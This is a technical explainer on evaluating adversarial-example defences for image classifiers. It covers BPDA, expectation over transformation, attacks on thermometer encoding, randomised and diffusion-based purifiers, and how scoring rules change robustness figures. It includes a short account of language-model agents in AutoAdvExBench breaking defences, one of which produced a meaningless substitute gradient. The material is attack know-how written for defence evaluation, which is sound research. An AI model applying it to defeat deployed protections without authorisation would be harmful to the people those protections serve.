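The stopgrad operation returns its argument unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant during differentiation. In the forward pass, the two copies of $s(x)$ cancel and leave $g(x)$. In the backward pass, only the first term contributes a derivative, that of $s$. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the same construction to optimise simulations of random reaction events. It argues that the bias is acceptable because an optimiser needs a useful direction rather than an exact gradient. Attackers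 don't have to write this line themselves, since libraries such as *advertorch v0.1* (2019) include a wrapper that takes a defence and a stand-in.

BPDA also works on steps that do have a derivative, and some evaluators use it there to save computation. For example, *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) treats a diffusion-based purifier as the identity because differentiating through it takes too much time and memory. This approximation can make the attack weaker.

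### Why the real defence still runs forward

Athalye and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler approach of replacing $g$ with $s$ altogether and attacking the resulting smooth model. It failed completely against PixelDefend, a purifier, and was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones.

One reason is that the attacker is no longer computing the defended model's loss. In the two-pixel example, a model without the filter computes its score from the unrounded values. A step of 0.015 gives (0.445, 0.605), for which the score is $1.335 - 1.21 - 0.1 = 0.025$. The attacker concludes that the image has crossed into class B and stops. But the filter rounds the image to (0.4, 0.6), so the defended model still classifies it as A.

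An attacker can also evaluate the gradient at the wrong point. The classifier in the example is linear, so its gradient is (3, −2) everywhere. But a neural network's gradient varies with its input, so the attacker needs the gradient at $g(x)$, the input the classifier receives. A stand-in's output may be unlike anything the classifier was trained on, even when the stand-in's derivative is useful.

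### Nine defences from one conference

The table shows the accuracy of the nine ICLR 2018 defences under Athalye and colleagues' attacks. If a defence's designers also combined it with adversarial training, the figure is for the defence alone.

| Defence | Dataset | What the attack used | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
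| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | BPDA | 55% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | High-confidence examples made on the undefended classifier | 5% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Ordinary gradient attacks | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, at half the usual budget | Ordinary gradient attacks | 15% |

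The first seven rows are the defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, and Defense-GAN is the only one the attacks did not break completely. Four of the seven attacks used BPDA. Averaging over the random draws broke two randomised defences, though for stochastic activation pruning the attackers also had to fix a division by near-zero numbers that made the gradients explode. The local intrinsic dimensionality method, which its designers did not intend as a defence, tries to detect adversarial examples by measuring distances between an input and its neighbours. It missed examples that the original classifier got wrong with high confidence, so the attackers did not need to differentiate through it.

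### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, set out to stop neural networks from behaving almost linearly, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Their method replaces each pixel value $x$ with $l$ separate numbers:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad k = 1, \dots, l$$

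With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. The row of ones lengthens as the pixel gets brighter, like the column in a thermometer. Each entry switches from 0 to 1 at a single brightness and is constant otherwise, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the switch, where it is undefined.

Ordinary PGD cannot run on such an input, so Buckman and colleagues built logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), an attack that searches over the encoded values. They also used it for adversarial training. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%, which Athalye and colleagues round to 80%.

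In their own results, adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced the new model's accuracy to 67%. The white-box attack reduced it less, which was a warning sign.

The identity cannot stand in for this encoding, because one number goes in and $l$ numbers come out. Athalye and colleagues used a ramp for each level instead:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\left(\max\left(x - k/l,\; 0\right),\; 1\right)$$

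For a pixel at 0.66, the ramps begin 0.56, 0.46, 0.36. Rounding each entry up to a whole number gives back the original encoding. (The paper says to round down, which must be a slip, since that would turn every entry in this example into zero.) The ramps' slopes are 1 for the six levels below the pixel's value and 0 for the four above it, so the backward pass adds up the classifier's gradient over the first six entries and assigns the total to the pixel.

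This approximation is crude. In the real step, a small rise in brightness would switch on the seventh entry, whose slope is zero in the stand-in, and a small fall would switch off only the sixth. But the approximation was good enough to break the defence. The stand-in should not run in the forward pass, because its ramps would give values such as 0.56 and 0.46 to a classifier that has only ever received zeros and ones.

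The table shows what happened to the two versions of the defence on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

| Model | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Even at half that budget, BPDA reduced the accuracy of a network defended only by the encoding to 1%, no better than an undefended network. The adversarially trained version kept some robustness, but less than the 47% accuracy that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which came from LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, so the model did not hold up against a stronger one. A defence that obstructs gradients can therefore also undermine adversarial training, which needs a working attack to generate its examples.

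### The input transformations of Guo and colleagues

Guo and colleagues, whose defence appeared at the same conference, left the classifier alone and transformed each image before classification. They tested five ways of doing so:

- cropping the image and rescaling it;
- reducing the bit depth, which means storing each colour value with fewer levels;
- JPEG compression;
- total variance minimisation, which drops random pixels and fills the gaps with a smooth reconstruction;
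- image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images and hides the seams.

The best of these defences kept a ResNet-50 classifier above 60% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest attack the researchers tried, with a normalised $\ell_2$ change of 0.01. Their white-box attacks had failed. They thought it "particularly crucial" that an attacker cannot know the random choices made at test time.

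Athalye and colleagues reproduced these results on a different classifier, Inception v3, and chose an attack for each transformation. Cropping and rescaling is differentiable, so EOT was enough. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression are deterministic and leave the image looking much the same, so they used BPDA with the identity. The last two transformations are both random and non-differentiable, so they combined BPDA with EOT. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defence, and the classifier gave every image the label the attacker had chosen.

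The size of the change is less certain than the result, because Athalye and colleagues give the budget as a root-mean-square change of 0.005 in their summary and 0.05 in their discussion. If Guo and colleagues' normalised figure is the length of the change divided by the length of the image, only the smaller number fits it, since the pixels of a typical photograph have a root-mean-square value of around 0.5. Athalye and colleagues also note that quilting might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the defence builds its quilts, but such an attacker would not have white-box access.

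### What BPDA needs

To use BPDA, the attacker must be able to compute the forward pass $g(x)$, both to find the point at which to evaluate the classifier's gradient and to check whether an attack has worked. If the defence draws random numbers, the attacker only needs to know their distribution and can draw new ones. But if the transformation depends on a secret key, an attacker without the key cannot compute $g(x)$.

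The stand-in's gradient must also point, on average, in a useful direction. The true gradient cannot serve as the standard for this, because it is zero or missing. What counts is whether a step of realistic size along $d(x)$ raises the real model's loss:

$$L\left(f(g(x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(d(x)))), y\right) > L\left(f(g(x)), y\right)$$

This does not have to hold at every step, as long as the gains outweigh the losses over the whole run. An attacker can measure it directly.

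Athalye and colleagues suggest choosing a stand-in whose output is similar to that of the real step. This is a good starting point, but functions with similar outputs can have very different slopes. For example, $x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, yet its slope varies between −9 and 11. If an attacker used it as a stand-in for a filter that barely changes the image, the slope would often have the wrong sign and move the attack in the wrong direction.

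The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) defence shows how much the choice of replacement matters in practice. It applies a random series of image transformations, some of which have no useful derivative. Its designers tested it in 2019 with BPDA, using small neural networks as stand-ins, each trained to reproduce the output of one transformation as closely as possible.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and attacked it with several kinds of gradient. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 40 steps of PGD with EOT. The table gives the accuracy under attack; without an attack, both versions scored about 88%.

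| Gradient used for the transformations | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Learned networks for most of them | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| The identity for all of them | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where one exists, learned networks elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact for all of them | – | 26.1% |

The learned networks did worse than simply treating the transformations as if they did nothing. Sitawarin and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Each output pixel of these networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, in images 224 pixels wide, so the networks could not imitate a crop, which moves parts of the picture much further. Training may also have produced poor fits, and it used only untransformed images, whereas during an attack most of the networks received images that other transformations had already altered. Finally, the backward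 pass multiplies all the approximations together, so one bad approximation can ruin the whole gradient.

The right-hand column shows the effect of using a stand-in where none is needed. The transformations there all had exact derivatives, and replacing them with the identity made the defence look 15 points more robust. An evaluator should therefore replace as little as possible. Sitawarin and colleagues also recommend that designers of random-transformation defences use only differentiable transformations, so that others can test the defences reliably.

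The identity is a good stand-in for a step that changes pixel values slightly, but not for one that moves pixels. *FenceBox* (2020) compares 15 transformations, all attacked with BPDA on 100 ImageNet images, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target of each attack. Reducing colour values to three bits, which is close to the rounding filter in the example, left 0% accuracy, and every attack reached its target. Random JPEG compression left 26% accuracy, and 47% of attacks reached their target. Five random distortions, which shift, stretch or crop the picture, left between 52% and 75% accuracy, and at most 4% of attacks reached their target.

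A stand-in can also fail when a defence runs many steps internally, because small errors in the stand-in accumulate with every step. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) describes a defence that transforms each input by running its own PGD-like procedure on it. The paper reports that BPDA, using smooth versions of the sign and projection operations, produced adversarial examples when the defence ran too few steps. If the attack fails at higher step counts, the result is hard to interpret because of the accumulated error.

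A test of AI agents gives a clearer picture of how often each requirement causes trouble. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked language models to break 51 implementations of published defences, giving them the code and a fixed order of work. The best agent on this set, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced a working forward pass for 31 of them and a differentiable version for 22. A single gradient step then yielded adversarial examples for 13, and a full iterative attack succeeded against 11. So for nine of the 22, the agent had a nonzero gradient that did not help find adversarial examples. In one of these cases, it had wrapped the non-differentiable step in a custom function that returned the sum of the input pixels as its "gradient". The code ran without an error, and only the one-step attack revealed that the direction was meaningless.

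Those agents ran on models from early 2025. In the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences. This order of work is just as useful to human evaluators, who should check a new stand-in with one step before spending hours on a long attack.

### A proposal to make the approximation fail

In 2020, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues tried to exploit these requirements. If BPDA works because $g(x) \approx x$, a defence might escape it by making $g(x)$ very different from $x$ while keeping the picture recognisable to the classifier. The first version of their paper listed four properties that a preprocessing function should have and proposed two functions. The journal version, *An Efficient Preprocessing-Based Approach to Mitigate Advanced Adversarial Attacks*, appeared online in April 2021 with three properties and one function.

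The function must leave predictions on clean images unchanged, have no usable derivative, and be hard to approximate with anything differentiable. To achieve this, it transforms the image in two stages. The first, which resembles JPEG compression, divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into frequencies and rounds these coarsely, especially the frequencies that adversarial changes tend to alter most. The second lays a grid over the image and randomly stretches or squeezes each cell, which drops 20–30% of the pixels and moves more than 90% of the rest.

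Qiu and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly. Every attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class and could change an image by a root-mean-square distance of at most 0.05, or about 13 of 256 brightness levels.

| Attack | Accuracy left | Attacker got the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | – |
| BPDA with the identity | 57% | 2% |
| BPDA with the identity, plus EOT over 30 draws | 58% | 7% |
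| BPDA with a trained neural network | Not reported | 0% |

These results are weaker than they look because, although the attacker rarely got the chosen class, the model still misclassified 42 of the 100 images under the second attack. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer would probably have done better. Qiu and colleagues say the defence would handle such attacks similarly, but they report no test against one.

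Their measure of how hard a function is to approximate is also flawed. They applied each function repeatedly to the same image, compared two of the outputs, and treated large differences as a sign of difficulty. This captures how much the function varies between runs, but an attacker has to approximate one run at a time and then average. Their function scored 0.22 on one measure of difference. Random resizing and padding scored 0.21, yet in the same paper BPDA with EOT made the classifier output the attacker's chosen class for every image protected that way.

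A large distance between $g(x)$ and $x$ does not by itself stop the attack if the attacker knows where the pixels went. Suppose that the filter in the two-pixel example swaps the pixels before rounding them, and that the image is (0.62, 0.43). The classifier again receives (0.4, 0.6) and outputs A. The identity stand-in applies the gradient (3, −2) to the wrong pixels, so a step of 0.03 gives (0.65, 0.40) and the score falls from −0.1 to −0.3. Swapping is differentiable, so the attacker can instead use a stand-in that swaps without rounding. This applies the gradient to the right pixels, and the same size of step gives (0.59, 0.46), which flips the class as before.

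The same approach should apply to Qiu and colleagues' function. Once the random grid is drawn, every pixel of the distorted image is a copy or a weighted average of known pixels, so the distortion has an exact derivative. Only the rounding of frequencies needs a substitute derivative, and that of the identity function is a reasonable guess. The attacker would draw many grids and average the gradients.

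Qiu and colleagues tried replacing the whole function with either the identity or a neural network, the two weaker options against BaRT. They suggest, as future work, that attacking only part of the function might make the approximation easier. Nobody appears to have published that attack or any other independent test of the defence.

An earlier case had already given reason to doubt such a result. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined ME-Net, which drops random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers had also replaced the entire preprocessing step with the identity, without averaging over its randomness. Tramèr and colleagues thought this use of BPDA too coarse and added EOT. Qiu and colleagues' comparison of defences lists ME-Net's accuracy under the combined attack as 13%.

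## Averaging over a defence's randomness

The attack on ME-Net needed expectation over transformation (EOT) because the defence drops different pixels on every run, so a change to the image that works against one run may fail against the next.

Suppose a defence tosses a coin and sends a two-pixel image through one of two filters. On heads, the gradient of the loss is (4, −1), and on tails it is (−2, 3). An attacker who sees only heads raises the first pixel by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the second by $\varepsilon$. This raises the loss by $5\varepsilon$ on heads but lowers it by $5\varepsilon$ on tails, so on average the attacker gains nothing. An attacker who sees only tails does the reverse and also gains nothing. The mean of the two gradients is (1, 1), so an attacker who averages them raises both pixels by $\varepsilon$, which raises the loss by $3\varepsilon$ on heads and $\varepsilon$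 on tails.

Tossing the coin again at every PGD step does not help the attacker, because the steps for heads and tails are exact opposites and cancel over a long run. So the attacker has to average the gradients before taking their signs.

### The identity behind EOT

Expectation over transformation dates from 2017, when Anish Athalye and three other researchers used it to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many camera angles. For a random transformation $t$ with distribution $T$, Athalye and colleagues write the identity behind it as

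$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

The left side is the gradient of the model's expected output. The right side is the expected gradient of a single run, which the attacker can estimate by sampling. The two are equal because an expectation is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The same holds for the expected loss, so at each PGD step the attacker draws $t_1, \dots, t_k$ and uses

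$$\hat{g}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L\left(f(t_j(x)), y\right)$$

If the defence averages its outputs over several runs before choosing a label, the attacker should average the outputs before computing the loss.

If one gradient entry has standard deviation $\sigma$ from draw to draw, the mean of $k$ independent draws has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws. Suppose an entry's noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation three times the size of the entry's true value. One draw gives the right sign 63% of the time, the mean of ten draws 85% and the mean of a hundred 99.96%. An attack can succeed with far fewer than a hundred draws per step, since it needs only most of the signs to be right and gets new draws at every step.

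### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed one of the two ICLR 2018 defences that relied mainly on randomness. The defence resizes a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The classifier needs no retraining, and with the defence Inception v3 still correctly classified 97.3% of the clean images it had classified correctly without it.

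Xie and colleagues tested three attackers by running their attacked images through the defence with new random patterns. One attacker did not know about the defence, one computed the attack for a single fixed pattern, and one tried to fool the model under 21 fixed patterns at once. The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3 in per cent. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for a very small change that fools the model.

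| Attack | Unaware of the defence | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, up to 10 brightness levels | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |

Knowing about the defence barely helped an attacker who used one pattern, but all three attacks were much stronger when they used 21 patterns. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy was 0.6% on the 21 patterns used to compute it and 62.9% on new patterns, so the attack had overfitted to its sample.

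EOT draws a few new patterns at each step, so it does not need to go through all 12,528, and the new draws stop it from overfitting to a fixed set. Xie and colleagues had thought that the strongest attack would have to fool every pattern at the same time, which they called "computationally impossible" and said might not even converge. When EOT was used on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 0.031, slightly less than the 10 brightness levels behind the 32.8% figure, accuracy fell to 0.0% and the classifier gave every image the label the attacker had chosen. Athalye and colleagues, who ran this test, counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten runs.

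### Stochastic activation pruning

The other randomised defence, stochastic activation pruning (SAP), works inside the network. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, apply it to a network that has already been trained. At each layer, SAP makes $r$ random draws from the activations (the layer's output values), with replacement. The probability of drawing activation $h_j$ is

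$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_i |h_i|}$$

SAP zeroes every activation it never drew. It divides the others by their chance of being drawn at least once, $1 - (1 - p_j)^r$, which keeps each activation's expected value unchanged.

Dhillon and colleagues, who designed SAP, tested it mostly with single-step attacks that averaged the gradient over 100 draws. Their published paper also includes an iterative attack that averages ten draws per step, although Athalye and colleagues say SAP was evaluated only with a single gradient step. At a budget of four brightness levels on CIFAR-10, the iterative attack left SAP with 76.7% accuracy, while the same attack computed on the network without SAP left only 50.8%. This gap is a common sign of gradient masking, and Dhillon and colleagues attributed it to the noise in SAP's gradients. Their iterative attack also took only four steps at this budget.

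Athalye and colleagues ran a much longer attack, again averaging ten draws per step, and reported that accuracy fell to 9% at $\varepsilon = 0.015$ and 0% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. The 0% figure is for a weakened copy of the defence, though papers still cite the result as a success for EOT.

Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that SAP averages its output over many forward passes, which Carlini had left out when he rebuilt it. To bring clean accuracy back to about 83%, he had to double the number of draws per layer, so his copy dropped fewer activations than the real defence. With the correct number of draws and an average over 100 passes, the EOT attack produced the attacker's chosen label on fewer than half the images, even after more than 10,000 iterations.

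Adversarial examples computed on the network without SAP did better, and were classified as the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore used BPDA, keeping the random dropping in the forward pass but removing it from the backward pass. This cut accuracy to 0.1% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. So SAP does not make the network robust, but averaging over ten draws was not enough to show this.

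This probably worked because SAP preserves the expected value of each activation, so the network without dropping is roughly the average of all the randomised ones, and its gradient contains no sampling noise. EOT may also be unsuitable here, because the identity behind it assumes that the distribution of the draws does not depend on the image. SAP's probabilities depend on the activations, which change with the image. Ordinary backpropagation through each draw misses this dependence, however many draws the attacker averages. Dhillon and Carlini did not test whether this contributed to the failure.

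### Choosing the number of draws

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) describes a defence designed to make averaging difficult. It passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, and trains the filters so that their gradients point in different directions. The table gives the robust accuracy (%) on ImageNet of a vision transformer with this defence, under PGD with EOT.

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
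|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0 | 77.2 | 76.1 |
| 4/255 | 57.6 | 44.4 | 38.6 |
| 8/255 | 37.5 | 24.8 | 18.5 |

At 4/255, apparent robustness fell by 19 points, to 38.6%, when the attack used twenty draws instead of five. Accuracy was still falling at twenty draws, so even 38.6% may be too high. Yet the paper's main comparison lists 64.2% for this model, from an attack that used five draws and BPDA.

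Five draws are too few, even though the defence has only four filters. If each draw picks a filter with equal probability, five draws miss at least one filter 77% of the time, ten draws 22% of the time, and twenty about 1%. An attacker could avoid this by computing one gradient through each filter and averaging the four, which gives the exact expected gradient with less computation than five random draws.

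Most defences have too many possible draws to average over all of them, so an attacker averages a sample, and the number of draws needed varies. Averaging barely helped PGD against QShield-Net. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), an attack on randomised purifiers improved substantially between one draw and five, but only marginally between five and ten. Averaging many draws can be slow. Dhillon and colleagues estimated that 1,000 draws of SAP for 512 images would take about six hours on eight GPUs. An evaluator can start with a small subset of images and double the number of draws, $k$, until robust accuracy stops falling. If it stops falling early, the cause may be a poor stand-in or a biased gradient, because more draws reduce only the noise.

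### Fixing the random seed

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same random numbers. If an evaluator uses one seed for both the attack and the test, the defence becomes a deterministic model and EOT is unnecessary. But this gives the attacker the random numbers in advance, which white-box access does not include.

This stronger test measures how much of a defence's robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the draw. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) quotes results from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), in which two diffusion-based purifiers kept only 16.8% and 5.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew the random numbers. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) classes EOT as a transfer attack because the attacker optimises against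 an average and the model then makes a new draw. That description is fair, but any attacker facing fresh randomness has the same mismatch, so a known-seed score should be reported alongside the EOT score and not replace it.

Fixing the seed during the attack and then testing with new draws is a mistake, because the attack overfits to one draw. Xie and colleagues' single-pattern attack failed this way. If a deployed defence always uses the same hidden seed, the seed is effectively a secret key, and the evaluator should test it as one.

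### Combining EOT with BPDA

Some defences are both random and non-differentiable, like the image quilting of Guo and colleagues. The attacker then needs a stand-in $s_t$ for each draw $t$ and follows the direction

$$d_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} J_{s_{t_j}}(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z = t_j(x)}$$

This is BPDA averaged over the random draws, but the stand-in has to match each draw. For example, if the defence shifts the image three pixels to the left, the backward pass has to undo that shift.

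The DRIFT filters are differentiable, and replacing them with the identity weakened the attack, as it did with BaRT. Guesmi and Shafique report 64.2% accuracy with the identity and 56.7% under EOT with the real gradients.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

A randomised model can classify the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a successful attack. The table uses invented error rates to show how much that choice affects the result. It assumes that the runs are independent, that all wrong votes go to the same class, and that a coin toss settles ties.

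| What counts as success (illustrative numbers) | Model wrong on 40% of draws | Model wrong on 60% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| One draw is wrong | 40% | 60% |
| A majority vote over ten draws is wrong | 27% | 73% |
| At least one of ten submissions is wrong | 99.4% | 99.99% |
| All ten draws are wrong | 0.01% | 0.6% |

If each attacked image were misclassified on 40% of random draws, an evaluator could report a robust accuracy of 60%, 73%, 0.6% or 99.99% for the same model and images, depending on how repeated draws were counted. Majority voting helps the defender when most draws are right and the attacker when most are wrong. It gives limited protection against an attacker who can resubmit an image, since a vote that fails 27% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in ten submissions.

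Requiring all ten draws to be wrong favours the defence, so the 0.0% for random resizing and padding is especially strong evidence against that defence. Under the same rule, the weakened copy of SAP scored just under 10% instead of 0%.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured how the scoring method affects results for a diffusion-based purifier. They scored the same attacked versions of 510 CIFAR-10 images twice, once with a single run of the defence and once with the average output of 50 runs.

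| Images | Accuracy with one run | Accuracy with 50 runs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Not attacked | 89.0% | 93.3% |
| Attacked with DiffAttack, an earlier method | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| Attacked with MEFA | 45.7% | 42.8% |

Averaging made the weaker attack look worse and the stronger one look better, much as voting does in the invented example, and the gap between them grew from 10 points to 19. Averaging also made the results more stable. In three trials on the same 60 images, robust accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one run and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50 runs.

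The original DiffAttack paper reported a robust accuracy of 46.9% for this type of purifier, though on different images. Du and colleagues warn that stopping at the first wrong answer and counting the image as broken overstates an attack's success. With a new random draw at each of 100 steps, even an unchanged image that the model gets wrong only 3% of the time would produce at least one error in 95% of attempts. To avoid this, the evaluator should save the final image and score it on new draws.

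The 50-run average is less noisy, but it measures a different defence, which runs 50 times per image and is also more accurate on clean images. If the deployed model runs only once, the evaluator should repeat the one-run test many times and report the mean. If users can submit the same image repeatedly, the evaluator should also state a number of submissions and report how often at least one of them fools the model.

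## Getting gradients through purifiers that run many steps

The diffusion-based purifier that Du and colleagues tested draws random numbers, which the attacker has to average over. It also runs a large neural network many times to clean one image, so even a single gradient takes a lot of computation. Purifiers of this kind rely on a generative model, which learns the patterns of ordinary images well enough to produce new ones. Their designers reason that an adversarial change makes an image less typical, so replacing the image with a similar but more typical one should remove the change.

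### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend, one of the nine ICLR 2018 defences, uses a PixelCNN, a network that estimates the probability of each pixel value from the values before it. The defence works through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a small distance of the original. A CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 such decisions, each depending on the earlier ones. PixelDefend's designers reported 46% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031 with an ordinary classifier behind the purifier. They dismissed attacking the two together because they argued that differentiating through the whole sequence would be slow and make the gradients vanish.

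Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid that computation and reduced accuracy to 9%. PixelDefend can change each pixel value only slightly, so its output stays close to its input and a simple function can replace it well when computing gradients. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

Defense-GAN changes the image more. It uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a short vector $z$ of random numbers into a picture. To purify an image, the defence searches by gradient descent for the vector whose picture is closest to it, and gives the classifier that picture instead:

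$$g(x) = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

Differentiating through this search requires differentiating through every step of gradient descent. Athalye and colleagues proposed avoiding this by reparameterisation. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and the purifier $g$ leaves its outputs unchanged, so $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. The defended model then computes $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$, which no longer involves the purifier, so the attacker can follow ordinary gradients with respect to $z$.

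For Defense-GAN, the obvious choice of $h$ is the generator itself. Athalye and colleagues found input vectors for which the generator's output was very close to a test image but was misclassified. So adversarial examples exist even among the generator's outputs, and a purifier that always found the closest output would pass them on unchanged.

The real Defense-GAN's search was only approximate, so when given an adversarial picture $h(z)$, it often returned a slightly different picture, which the classifier labelled correctly. The condition $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ therefore held for the ideal purifier but not for the actual one. Athalye and colleagues fell back on BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of the MNIST images, leaving the 55% accuracy listed earlier. That accuracy is poor evidence for the idea behind the defence, because a better search would bring Defense-GAN closer to its design but also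 make it easier to attack by reparameterisation.

### Adding noise and taking it away

Diffusion models have since replaced both kinds of generator. During training, such a model receives images with various amounts of random noise added and learns to predict the noise. Nie and colleagues turned this into a purifier called DiffPure in 2022. It first adds noise to the image in $T$ small steps, which amount to a single formula:

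$$x_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\beta_t)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\beta_t$ sets how much of it enters at step $t$. The purifier then removes the noise one step at a time. In the common version known as DDPM, each step is

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t \xi_t$$

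where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the trained network's estimate of the noise, and $\xi_t$ is fresh noise of strength $\sigma_t$. The last image, $x_0$, goes to the classifier.

The noise is meant to mask the adversarial change. With the schedule in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), 100 steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels out of 256, while the usual attacker can shift a pixel by up to 8 levels. Nie and colleagues proved that adding more noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike.

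Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the theorem does not guarantee that the purified picture still belongs to the right class. Heavy noise also destroys content that the classifier needs, and the purifier may then reconstruct a plausible picture of something else. Kang, Song and Li (2023) found in their *DiffAttack* tests that purifiers with a moderate number of steps were the most robust, because short ones were easier to attack and long ones made more mistakes on clean images.

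Reparameterisation doesn't work on these purifiers because each run adds new noise, so there is no set of images that they reliably return unchanged.

### What one gradient costs

Every operation in a diffusion purifier has a derivative, so in principle automatic differentiation can handle it. If $r_t$ is the denoising step that produces $x_{t-1}$ from $x_t$, the purifier's Jacobian is a product with one factor per step:

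$$J_g(x) = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\; J_{r_1} J_{r_2} \cdots J_{r_T}$$

To multiply by these factors, the software needs the intermediate values that the network computed in every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. If one call to the network stores a gigabyte, 100 calls store 100 gigabytes. DiffPure calls a network with tens of layers hundreds of times, so Kang and colleagues count thousands of layers in its computation. They argue that gradients could vanish or explode over that many layers, as they do when a defence feeds its output back into itself.

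Averaging over the noise multiplies the computation an attack needs. Lee and Kim ran 200 steps of PGD with 20 noise draws per step, or 4,000 gradients per image. Computing each gradient through 100 denoising steps would take 400,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. Many evaluators have therefore used approximations.

### Why the identity stand-in fails for diffusion

The approximation that takes the least computation treats the purifier as the identity, as in BPDA. The attacker still has to run the purifier forward, but doesn't need to store anything from that run. Before 2022, most designers of diffusion-based purifiers considered this the strongest attack available.

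Suppose that in all ordinary two-pixel images the pixels are equal, so a purifier replaces both with their average. The classifier's gradient is (3, −2), as in the earlier examples. Using the identity stand-in, the attacker raises the first pixel by 0.03 and lowers the second by 0.03. The average stays the same, so the purifier erases the whole change. Multiplying the gradient by the purifier's true Jacobian, which has 0.5 in every entry, gives (0.5, 0.5). The attacker then raises both pixels by 0.03, which raises both the average and the classifier's score by 0.03.

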